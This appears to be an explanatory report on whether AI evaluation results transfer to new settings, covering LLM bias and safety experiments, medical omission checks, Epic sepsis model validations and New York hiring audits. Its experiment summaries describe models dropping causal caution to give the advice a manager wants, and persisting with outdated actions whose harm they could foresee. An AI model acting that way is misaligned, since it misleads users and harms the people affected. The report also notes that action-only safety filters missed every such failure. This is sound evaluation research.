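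A higher rate also may not mean more bias. Basu and Chakraborty accept that their question may measure knowledge of stereotypes rather than a tendency to act on them. A model that chooses more stereotypes for 1990 could be describing the attitudes of the time accurately. In a small hiring experiment, models predicted which candidate most managers would prefer. GPT-3.5 chose a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, 20% of the time for 2024 and 2% for 1985. Claude and Gemini always chose the candidate with a Harvard MBA, whatever the year or place.

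On 2,000 items translated into Hindi and Chinese, the stereotype rates of four models stayed within 2.4 points of their English rates, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But on new items written for Swahili, all four models had a stereotype rate of zero. Basu and Chakraborty attribute this to the models' poor command of the language, which an auditor could easily mistake for an absence of bias.

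### The same data for analysis or advice

The user's goal can matter even more. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave models business statistics too weak to establish cause and effect. In one of the six scenarios, companies that had adopted AI had labour costs 15% lower on average, but those companies might also have differed in size or industry. Okumura wrote two versions of each scenario, one requesting an academic analysis and the other requesting management advice to present at a meeting. Four models answered each version of every scenario ten times, giving 480 answers.

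Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers from 0 to 3. An answer counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, which required naming a specific problem such as another possible cause. In a separate run, Okumura asked the models to reconsider their advice "from the perspective of causal relationships".

| Model | Cautious in academic analysis | Cautious in management advice | Cautious after the request to reconsider |
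|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

If an auditor required 90% of answers to be cautious, all four models would pass on the academic prompts and fail badly on the practical ones. The ranking hardly changed, with Gemini last on both sets of prompts and the other three tied or nearly tied.

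The models could recognise the weaknesses in the data, since most did so when asked to reconsider. But the academic prompt also included an instruction to consider causal relationships, and the advice prompt didn't. The experiment may therefore measure the effect of this reminder as much as the effect of a practical purpose. The difference between the prompts matters for explaining the drop, but it matters less to an auditor, because few managers will add such a reminder themselves.

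The number of scenarios is a more serious limit. In the advice condition, 34 of the 35 cautious answers came from a single scenario, in which the user asked how to judge whether to adopt AI. The other five prompts already assumed a course of action, and only 1 of their 200 answers was cautious. Repeating each prompt ten times gives a good estimate for that prompt but doesn't show how often real requests resemble it. All the prompts were in Japanese, and Opus 4.7 graded its own answers along with the others. Okumura checked 50 of the grades and agreed with 90% of them, but all 50 were for advice from Opus.

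### When a new fact reverses the safe action

Unlike in those experiments, the new context in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) changes which answer is right. One scenario involves a file server with unusually high disk activity. If a scheduled archiving job explains the activity, the safe choice is to wait. But if a monitor then shows a process rapidly encrypting files, the safe choice is to stop that process, because waiting lets the damage spread.

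The main experiment used 351 multiple-choice questions from PacifAIst, a benchmark about conflicts between human safety and an AI system's goals, resources or survival. For each question, a language model wrote an update that made the originally safe option harmful. Two people checked 88 of the updates, and after settling their disagreements, the researchers accepted 83 as valid. Twelve models then answered every question with and without its update, and their answers were scored against an answer key.

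Average accuracy fell from 87.2% to 68.3%. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it repeated the outdated answer 32.4% of the time. The rate was 15.1% for everyday commonsense questions treated the same way, and all twelve models did worse on the safety questions.

| Model | Accuracy before the update | Accuracy after it | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 26.8% | 1st to 12th |
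| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 62.4% | 2nd to 10th |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.8% | 83.8% | Joint 4th to 1st |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.2% | 55.8% | 11th to 11th |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 84.9% | 81.5% | 12th to 3rd |

Across all twelve models, the correlation between the two rankings is about −0.3, so a high rank before the update did not predict a high rank after it. But the original ranking was not very informative, because the first and last models were only 5.4 points apart and each score has a standard error of nearly 2 points. The updated questions separated the models much more clearly.

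Most failures don't seem to come from misunderstanding the update. Choi and Kwon asked three models to predict the result of the outdated action, and the models correctly predicted the harm in 271 of the 320 cases where they had chosen that action. Whether the system prompt described the update as verified or unverified had a large effect. Seven models gave the outdated answer 25.0% of the time in the standard test, 22.5% when the prompt called the update verified, and 44.4% when it called the update unverified. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from 17.2% to 78.1%.

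Scepticism about an update can be reasonable if anyone can type one into the system, but dangerous if the update comes from a reliable alarm. An auditor therefore has to know where the update came from before deciding which response counts as safe. Choi and Kwon also wrote 24 practical scenarios in which the updates came from monitors and sensors. Six models rarely stuck with the outdated action in these scenarios, and the highest rate was about 5%. The scenarios differ from PacifAIst in other ways too, but the results suggest that failure rates from the main experiment would poorly predict those of a system that reads its own sensors.

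### Scoring with and without the user's circumstances

The same advice can be safe for one person and risky for another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 48 questions about health and money, such as whether to pay off debt or invest. People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might have heavy debt, a chronic illness and little support from family or friends.

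OpenAI's o3 rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. It received only the question and the answer in context-blind scoring, and also the client's profile in context-aware scoring. The models that wrote the answers never received the profile, so the answers were identical in both conditions.

Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, which means "safe". With one, they scored 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability. For medium vulnerability, the score stayed about the same for financial advice and fell to about 4 for health advice. For high vulnerability, it fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". All three models showed this pattern. With a pass mark of 5, the advice would pass when scored without a profile but fail for the most vulnerable users. Averaging over all users could hide the problem. If one user in ten is highly vulnerable, a two-point drop for that group lowers the average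 by only 0.2.

Real users often mention their circumstances, which might help the model give safer advice. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts from a profile to the question and collecting new answers. For highly vulnerable clients, the context-aware score rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the context-blind score. Adding the facts that professionals considered most relevant did not give significantly different results from adding the ones that users said they would mention, and the two lists overlapped heavily.

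The direction of these results is plausible, but their size is uncertain. The instructions for context-aware scoring allowed the judge to subtract a point for high vulnerability and add one for low vulnerability. Up to half of the two-point drop could therefore come from the instructions. No doctors or financial advisers checked the judge's ratings.

The practical scenarios from Choi and Kwon allow a cleaner comparison because each has a clear right answer. Three automatic filters saw only the model's proposed action, such as logging a problem and waiting for a person to review it. They let through all 24 actions that the updates had made harmful. A judge that also saw the current situation caught all 24 and blocked none of the correct actions. This is a best case for the judge, which received exactly the facts that made each action dangerous, but it shows that a scorer without those facts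 can miss every failure of this kind.

Auditors can sometimes fix this without running the system again. If they have kept the original answers, they can rescore those answers against profiles of the new users. They need new answers only if the new system will also tell the model who the user is.

### Omission thresholds that carried over

Transfer mostly worked in one medical experiment. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks AI-written summaries of medical documents for omissions. A judge model scores each sentence of the original document for importance and for how likely it is to be missing from the summary. The software shows a clinician each sentence for which both scores reach their thresholds. The aim is to miss, on average, no more than 15% of the important omissions in a document.

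To set the thresholds, Bedi and colleagues started at zero, where the clinician sees every sentence and the software misses nothing. They then made the thresholds stricter in a fixed order. At each step, they used a sample of documents to test whether they could rule out a true miss rate above 15%, with a 5% risk of error. They stopped at the first failure and, of the thresholds that had passed, chose those that showed the clinician the fewest sentences.

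This procedure creates a safety margin, because a limited sample can rule out a 15% miss rate only if the observed rate is well below 15%. On new documents from the same datasets, the thresholds missed between 2.0% and 10.4% of omissions.

Bedi and colleagues then applied the thresholds from each of five datasets to the other four, without adjusting them. Nineteen of the 20 transfers stayed within the 15% limit.

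| Documents used to set the thresholds | Omissions missed on the same kind of document | Omissions missed on the other four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations between doctors and patients | 5.2% | 0.4% to 5.5% |
| Records of hospital stays | 10.3% | 0.4% to 7.9% |
| Chest X-ray reports | 2.1% | 5.7% to 11.1% |
| Discharge records | 9.1% | 0.6% to 15.5% |
| Biomedical research articles | 7.4% | 0.4% to 11.6% |

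Thresholds set on X-ray reports missed omissions about five times as often on conversations and research articles, so the miss rate did not carry over. The rate still stayed below 15% in all but one case, because it had started far enough under that limit. The exception, from discharge records to hospital stays, exceeded the limit by only half a percentage point.

The thresholds with a guarantee gave clinicians 1.08 to 2.51 times as much to review as thresholds chosen for efficiency without one. Even on the datasets used to set the guaranteed thresholds, clinicians would have to review 26% of the sentences in X-ray reports, 29% in conversations and 62% to 72% in the three longer kinds of document. For a typical discharge record, that means 236 of about 359 sentences. The guarantee has to be weighed against this workload, because software that shows every sentence would pass in any hospital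 without saving any time.

The margin also did not protect against every kind of change. GPT-5 produced the omission labels, and two clinicians separately labelled a small set of documents. On 15 conversations, the software missed 3.3% of the omissions that GPT-5 had identified, 6.7% of one clinician's and 21.0% of the other's. These figures are imprecise because there were so few documents, but a different opinion about which omissions are important raised the miss rate further above the limit than any change of dataset did.

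Bedi and colleagues still recommend setting new thresholds in each setting, since the formal guarantee doesn't cover transferred ones. This can take as few as 19 labelled documents if the software misses nothing in them. With more documents, the margin can be smaller, so clinicians have less to read. The estimated computing cost for 100 documents ranged from $0.58 for X-ray reports to about $114 for discharge records, so setting new thresholds may cost a hospital less than having clinicians read the extra sentences.

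### When levels move and when rankings move

The studies use different scales, so their effect sizes are only roughly comparable. Still, changing what the user asked for had by far the largest typical effect.

| Change of context | Effect on the score | Effect on the ranking of models |
|---|---|---|
| Management advice instead of causal analysis | Caution fell by 82 to 85 points | Almost none |
| A fact that reverses the safe action | Accuracy fell by 3 to 64 points, 19 on average | Large |
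| A dissimilar instead of a similar audience | Stereotyped choices rose by 0 to 13 points | Large for DeepSeek |
| A judge that knows the user is highly vulnerable | Safety fell by about 2 points on a 7-point scale | Not tested |
| Another kind of medical document | Missed omissions changed by up to 10 points | Not tested |

A large change in scores leaves the ranking intact if it is about the same for every model. In Okumura's experiment, all four models lost nearly the same amount, so their order barely changed. In Choi and Kwon's experiment, the original scores were within 5.4 points of each other, but some models lost 60 points more than others, so the order changed completely.

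Before reusing a ranking, an auditor can estimate how much each model's score will change by asking it the same questions in the old and new contexts. A hundred questions are enough to detect a drop as large as Llama 3.1 8B's, but not to distinguish a model whose score falls by 17 points from one whose score falls by 20.

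## Clinical prediction models measured at new hospitals

Moving a model to a new site changes many parts of its deployment at once, whereas a controlled experiment can change one at a time. Medicine has the longest record of such moves. Hospitals buy risk models from outside developers, and researchers have often recomputed a developer's metric on a hospital's own patients.

The usual metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops a disease than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random scores have an AUROC of 0.5, and a model that ranks every such pair correctly has an AUROC of 1.

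### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic health records in the US, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on data from three sites.

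In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and found an AUROC of 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts for 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). Only about 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight to find one case. Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to most of the septic patients the model identified. An alert might have helped the other 183, who made up 7% of all patients with sepsis.

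Part of the gap comes from how sepsis was defined. Singh explains in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic used billing codes to identify cases and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores from after the intervention. Singh says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

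Later studies fit this explanation. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites two that tested the first version of Epic's model. One that also relied on billing codes found an AUROC of 0.83. The other counted only predictions made before treatment and found 0.47, which is worse than chance.

Results also vary when one research team does all the measuring. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) compared nine hospitals in one network and found AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of encounters, had the lowest AUROCs, and the two with the least had the highest. IHPI's summary of the study suggests that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. The correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC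 is about −0.8 across all nine hospitals but only about −0.2 without the two high-sepsis hospitals, so the sepsis rate alone is a poor guide to how the model will perform at hospitals with more typical rates.

Some of Epic's figures were more accurate. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of Epic's models and pooled the AUROCs for the five models with more than one study.

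| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC elsewhere | Range between sites or patient groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| Death within a set period | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |

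The deterioration model's average was almost the same at new hospitals. But the average doesn't predict the result at a particular hospital, since even the seven hospitals of one health system ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. Some of the lowest figures in the table come from unusual groups, such as patients with COVID-19 or those receiving intravenous antibiotics at home.

### What a stable AUROC can hide

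The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% develop the disease. Researchers often summarise calibration with an intercept, which should be 0, and a slope, which should be 1, as in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (2026). A negative intercept means the model overestimates risk overall, and a slope below 1 means its predictions are too extreme.

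Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated at a hospital where 10% of patients develop sepsis, and is then used at one where 2% do. If septic patients have the same mix of characteristics at both hospitals, and so do non-septic patients, the AUROC doesn't change. But the model now overestimates risk. Each patient's predicted odds of sepsis should be multiplied by (2/98)/(10/90), or about 0.18, so a patient with a predicted risk of 30% has an actual risk of about 7%.

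Alerts from a fixed threshold are also less likely to be correct at the second hospital, because their predictive value depends on the base rate of sepsis, which is lower there. If the threshold catches 60% of septic patients and flags 10% of the rest at both hospitals, the first hospital gets 150 alerts per 1,000 patients, of which 60 are correct. The second gets 110, of which 12 are correct. Staff there have to evaluate about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis, compared with 2.5 at the first hospital.

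The second hospital can correct the predicted risks by subtracting 1.69 from every patient's log-odds. But this keeps the patients in the same order, so finding the same number of cases with fewer false alarms would require a model that ranks patients better.

### The locally tuned version

In 2022 Epic released a second version of the sepsis model, which each health system tunes on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, and more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using the same definition of sepsis at each, and found the threshold at each site at which the model caught 60% of cases.

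| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case within the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, and three of the four sites reached at least 0.83. On the same patients, the first version's AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and were lower than the new version's at every site. Local tuning may explain much of these results, but its effect can't be determined from this study because all four sites had tuned the model.

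The thresholds didn't transfer between hospitals. Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would catch fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. A higher AUROC also didn't guarantee fewer false alarms per case caught. MetroHealth has the best AUROC and a third of Oregon's false positive rate, but a smaller share of its flagged patients have sepsis because sepsis is less than a third as common there as at Oregon.

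The 60% figure also excludes patients who became septic in the first hour before a blood count came back, because the model has no reliable score until then. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If they count as missed, the threshold at Michigan catches 42% of cases instead of 60%.

Testing a model after deployment can also make its alerts look more accurate than they are, because an alert may prompt a clinician to order cultures and antibiotics, which then count as evidence of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant rise in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, so this bias was probably small.

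Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They tested a locally trained version on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern US. The AUROC was 0.88 at the large academic hospitals and 0.89 at the two critical access hospitals, which are small and usually rural. But sepsis occurred in 3.9% of encounters at the academic hospitals and only 0.9% at the critical access hospitals. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alerts that are correct, averaged over all thresholds, was 0.25 at the academic hospitals and 0.12 at the critical access hospitals. An auditor who compared only AUROCs would miss this difference.

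The scores were poorly calibrated. When Dutta and colleagues read them as probabilities, the scores differed from the observed risk by about 5 percentage points on average, more than the overall sepsis rate of 2.9%. A hospital could still use the scores to rank patients, but shouldn't tell a clinician that a score of 60 means a 60% risk.

The AUROC depends on which patients an auditor includes. It was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of all encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Sepsis was very rare among these patients, and ranking them below septic ones is comparatively easy. Including more people who were never very ill can therefore raise the same model's AUROC substantially. The AUROC also varied with the definition of sepsis, from 0.85 to 0.89 to 0.94 under three standard definitions.

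### Estimating errors without local outcomes

All these studies relied on labels showing which patients had sepsis. A hospital considering a new model may have no such labels, and the original hospital's labels may be incomplete. If doctors order a blood test only for some patients, nobody knows what it would have shown for the rest.

In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) developed a method for estimating a model's error under both conditions. They used eICU, a database of more than 200,000 US intensive-care admissions. They trained models on data from hospital 208, whose patients are close to average in age and ethnicity, and estimated the models' errors at three other hospitals. Hospital 443 has younger patients and more African American patients, hospital 199 has more white patients, and hospital 283 has older patients and more patients of unknown or "other"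 ethnicity.

The method first estimates the average error for each kind of patient from the tested patients at hospital 208. It then averages those estimates over the patients at the new hospital. Next, it corrects the result using the difference between the actual and estimated errors of the tested patients, each weighted by

weight = (how common such patients are at the new hospital ÷ how common they are at the old one) ÷ probability of being tested

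For example, if patients over 80 are twice as common at the new hospital and the old hospital tested half of its patients over 80, each one tested gets a weight of four. The remaining bias depends on the mistakes in the error estimates multiplied by the mistakes in the weights, so it is small if the estimates and weights are both fairly accurate.

Ulichney and Coston tested their method on real patients with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true error. Their estimate, which corrects for both patient mix and missing tests, had the least bias at all three new hospitals. Correcting only for patient mix overestimated the error. Correcting only for missing tests worked at hospital 208 but gave biased estimates elsewhere. The combined method wasn't always clearly more accurate overall. A simpler one had similar total error at two of the three hospitals, and the results for hospital 283 were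 too uncertain to compare.

The researchers then predicted four real laboratory results. The estimated error changed substantially between hospitals for a marker of heart strain and for low blood oxygen, but was more stable for markers of heart muscle damage and general muscle damage. For heart strain, the uncorrected error from hospital 208 was well below the corrected estimates for hospitals 443 and 199. Nobody knows the true error in this part of the study because the untested patients have no results.

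The method assumes that a patient's recorded features explain who gets tested, and that patients with the same features have the same risk at both hospitals. Neither assumption can be checked with the available data. The first seems doubtful here because a doctor may order a heart test for chest pain, and the features cover only demographics, admission details and the type of unit. In simulations where a hidden factor affected both testing and outcomes, every method became biased. The estimate could help a hospital decide whether a model is worth testing, but it is weak grounds for not testing the model.

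### Repeating the validation at every hospital

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that passing a test at one or a few outside hospitals should not count as proof that a model works in general. Researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, and many models use inputs that reflect how a hospital operates as well as how ill its patients are. Youssef and colleagues question how a model could predict readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

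One proposal is recurring local validation. Each hospital tests the model on its own past records, then runs it in silent mode, where it produces scores that don't affect care. The hospital tunes the model on the new data and repeats the validation after deployment. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) expect performance to vary because patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time.

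The Epic results support testing locally more strongly than they support abandoning outside studies. A hospital choosing between products can learn from results elsewhere before it spends money on its own test, and the range between sites shows how much performance can vary. Clinicians don't see alerts during a silent-mode test, so it can't show how they will respond, and the hospital needs a further check once the model is in use.

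How often to repeat the test is less clear. According to IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Epic sepsis alerts jumped when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. But Dutta and colleagues detected no drift over almost six months in 2024. Testing at a fixed interval could miss a sudden change like the one in the pandemic, and could waste effort when little is changing.

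Small hospitals may not be able to do all this. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* reports shortages of technical infrastructure, dedicated staff, funding and data. According to MedTech Dive, only 61% of US hospitals that used predictive models in 2023 had evaluated them.

Tuning a model takes far more data than checking its performance. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for tuning its second sepsis model. At the rate Dutta and colleagues observed, an average critical access hospital would need nearly three years to collect that many. In under six months it would see about 50 sepsis cases, enough to measure a sensitivity of 60% to within about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a fall to 33%, the first version's sensitivity at Michigan.

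*Exploring the limits of localization* (2026) compared shared and single-hospital models for predicting kidney injury around the time of surgery. A model trained on pooled data did better than the local model at every hospital. A federated model, which hospitals train together by exchanging model parameters but not patient records, did better than the local model at the vast majority of hospitals, and hospitals with few cases gained the most. These results count against building a separate model for each hospital, but a shared model still needs a local test and a suitable threshold.

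Hospitals can also share the work of validation. In the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues, each health system ran the same analysis on its own patients, and the researchers pooled the results without moving patient data. A small hospital could join such a study without designing its own metrics, but it would still need someone to extract the records and identify the sepsis cases.

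## The four-fifths rule in and beyond New York hiring audits

Hiring audits mostly compare groups' selection rates because employers rarely learn how the applicants they rejected would have done in the job, whereas a hospital can check a sepsis score against later diagnoses. The usual pass mark is an impact ratio of 0.8, which US federal agencies introduced in 1978 to help them choose which employers to investigate. Software developers and auditors have since reused it for other purposes, and readers often apply it to the bias audits that employers publish under New York City's Local Law 144.

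### A filter for federal investigators

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment, but it was unclear whether this covered tests that screened out more Black than white applicants without any intention to discriminate. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* that such tests could be illegal. Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test, and neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact.

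Several federal agencies enforced the law, each with its own guidelines on tests. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, describe how four agencies agreed on the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the Guidelines, employers must validate a test, or show that it is related to the job, only if it has an adverse impact on some group. Validation is complicated and expensive, and the definition of adverse impact determined which employers had to do it. The agencies defined it as a selection rate for any group that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

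They called the four-fifths rule a "rule of thumb" and allowed exceptions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if there were few applicants. Investigators should also consider who applied. A recruitment drive can bring in many more applicants from a disadvantaged group and lower that group's selection rate, even though the employer did nothing wrong.

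Courts haven't adopted the ratio as their test either. In 1988 the Supreme Court remarked that it had "not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts". Judges usually look at formal significance tests to see whether a gap could be due to chance. A low ratio is sometimes enough to open a case, but that is only the first of three steps. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, and the applicant can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative that does less harm. Raghavan and Kim conclude that an employer can lose a disparate impact case with a ratio above four-fifths or win one with a ratio below it.

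The ratio doesn't account for sample size. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, for a ratio of 0.67. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. If the small firm hired one more woman and one fewer man, its ratio would still be 0.67, but with men hired at the lower rate. Even at the larger firm, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

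The four-fifths rule often raises false alarms in small samples. Suppose a tool gives every applicant a 30% chance of selection, and 100 men and 100 women apply. The lower selection rate will be less than four-fifths of the higher one about 30% of the time. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, this happens about 0.1% of the time.

The pass mark is also stricter for some jobs than for others. Raghavan and Kim imagine an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants. This employer fails with a ratio of 0.75. A second employer hires 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants and passes with a ratio of 0.81, although it turns away 27% of its Black applicants and only 10% of its white ones. The first employer may not be the greater threat to equal opportunity.

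### Federal standing in 2026

The Guidelines lost much of their federal support in 2026. On 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The office concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal results alone, whatever the employer probably intended. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment.

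Its main argument is that employers who fear liability for statistical disparities have a reason to adjust their decisions by race, since nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others. The office cites New Haven's fire department, which threw out a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court held in *Ricci v. DeStefano* that this was illegal discrimination. The office now interprets Title VII as prohibiting only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and it presumes that tests are job-related.

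Former agency leaders disagree, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the two kinds of discrimination claim as compatible, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

Raghavan and Kim criticise the four-fifths rule for a different reason: they want regulators to test hiring algorithms more thoroughly. But like the Office of Legal Counsel, they assume that employers will aim for whatever number keeps them out of trouble.

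The opinion did not repeal the Guidelines, and the Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged that they were still in effect. Other parts of the government have since moved at different speeds:

- On 24 June, two weeks after the opinion, the White House's regulatory office renewed the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029, as DirectEmployers (2026) reports.
- The federal personnel office removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* gives 31 July as the effective date and expects little practical impact on private employers.
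- The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive rules under the Guidelines. The National Law Review reports a projected final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The EEOC says that this would not affect how other agencies interpret the Guidelines.

As of early December 2026, the EEOC had apparently not issued the final rule. Disparate impact has a firmer basis than the Guidelines because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. A ratio above 0.8 was never proof of compliance with federal law, and the government is now withdrawing the guideline that audit reports cite when they present it as proof.

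### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's law doesn't include the four-fifths rule or any other minimum impact ratio. It requires employers to have the tool independently audited every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Breaking these requirements carries a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation, but the law doesn't stop an employer from using a tool after publishing a low ratio. Readers who want a pass-or-fail result usually apply the 0.8 threshold themselves.

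The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Wright, Muenster and colleagues point out in *Null Compliance* (2024) that the law can therefore require an audit from one employer but not from another using identical software. Each employer decides whether its own tool is covered.

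Auditors can also leave out impact ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and can use "test data" if there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. They can pool records from several employers that use the same tool, including records for different kinds of job. An employer can therefore rely on an audit that includes little or no data about its own applicants.

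Pooling can hide a disparity. In this invented example, two employers use the same scoring tool, but the small one sets a higher cut-off.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Small employer | 20 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Pooled | 520 of 1,100 | 508 of 1,100 | 0.98 |

The small employer could publish the 0.98. Pooling can also create a disparity where neither employer has one. Suppose one employer selects 50% of its 800 male applicants and 50% of its 200 female applicants, and another selects 10% of its 200 male applicants and 10% of its 800 female applicants. Each has a ratio of 1.00, but together they select 42% of men and 18% of women, for a ratio of 0.43.

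The law also requires audits to cover each sex, race and ethnicity category in the EEO-1 report, which employers file with the federal EEOC. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish that report, so the city may have to define the categories itself.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no public repository, so they spent hundreds of hours searching employers', vendors' and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs.

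Three quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't tell which kind the rest used. Some of the test data had no visible connection to real hiring. One audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, and another used data that produced the same selection rate for every group. A random generator that ignores race and sex will tend to give ratios near 1 in a large sample, whatever the real tool does.

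Readers also usually couldn't tell how much of an audit's historical data came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different employers, and thought it likely that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had all posted results from the same analyses of HireVue tools. The pooling rule may well allow this, but a job applicant reading JetBlue's audit would reasonably assume that it describes JetBlue.

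The audits also left out much of the information needed to judge whether they apply elsewhere. In 62% of them the researchers couldn't identify the job, and in 86% they couldn't find when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires that date. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a matching report from 2024. Some of the 2024 reports seemed to use data from the same period as the 2023 ones, and so to add no new evidence.

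At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of audits. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. When Gerchick and colleagues treated each such breakdown as a separate result, 23% had at least one ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those low results, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths of a white group's. The other 59% showed no clear pattern. Chance could explain some of them, because dividing applicants into many groups leaves some groups small.

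### Ratios above 1 and missing applicants

In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1. This should be impossible, since the law defines the ratio as a group's rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Gerchick and colleagues attribute most of these cases to different interpretations of which groups can serve as the comparison.

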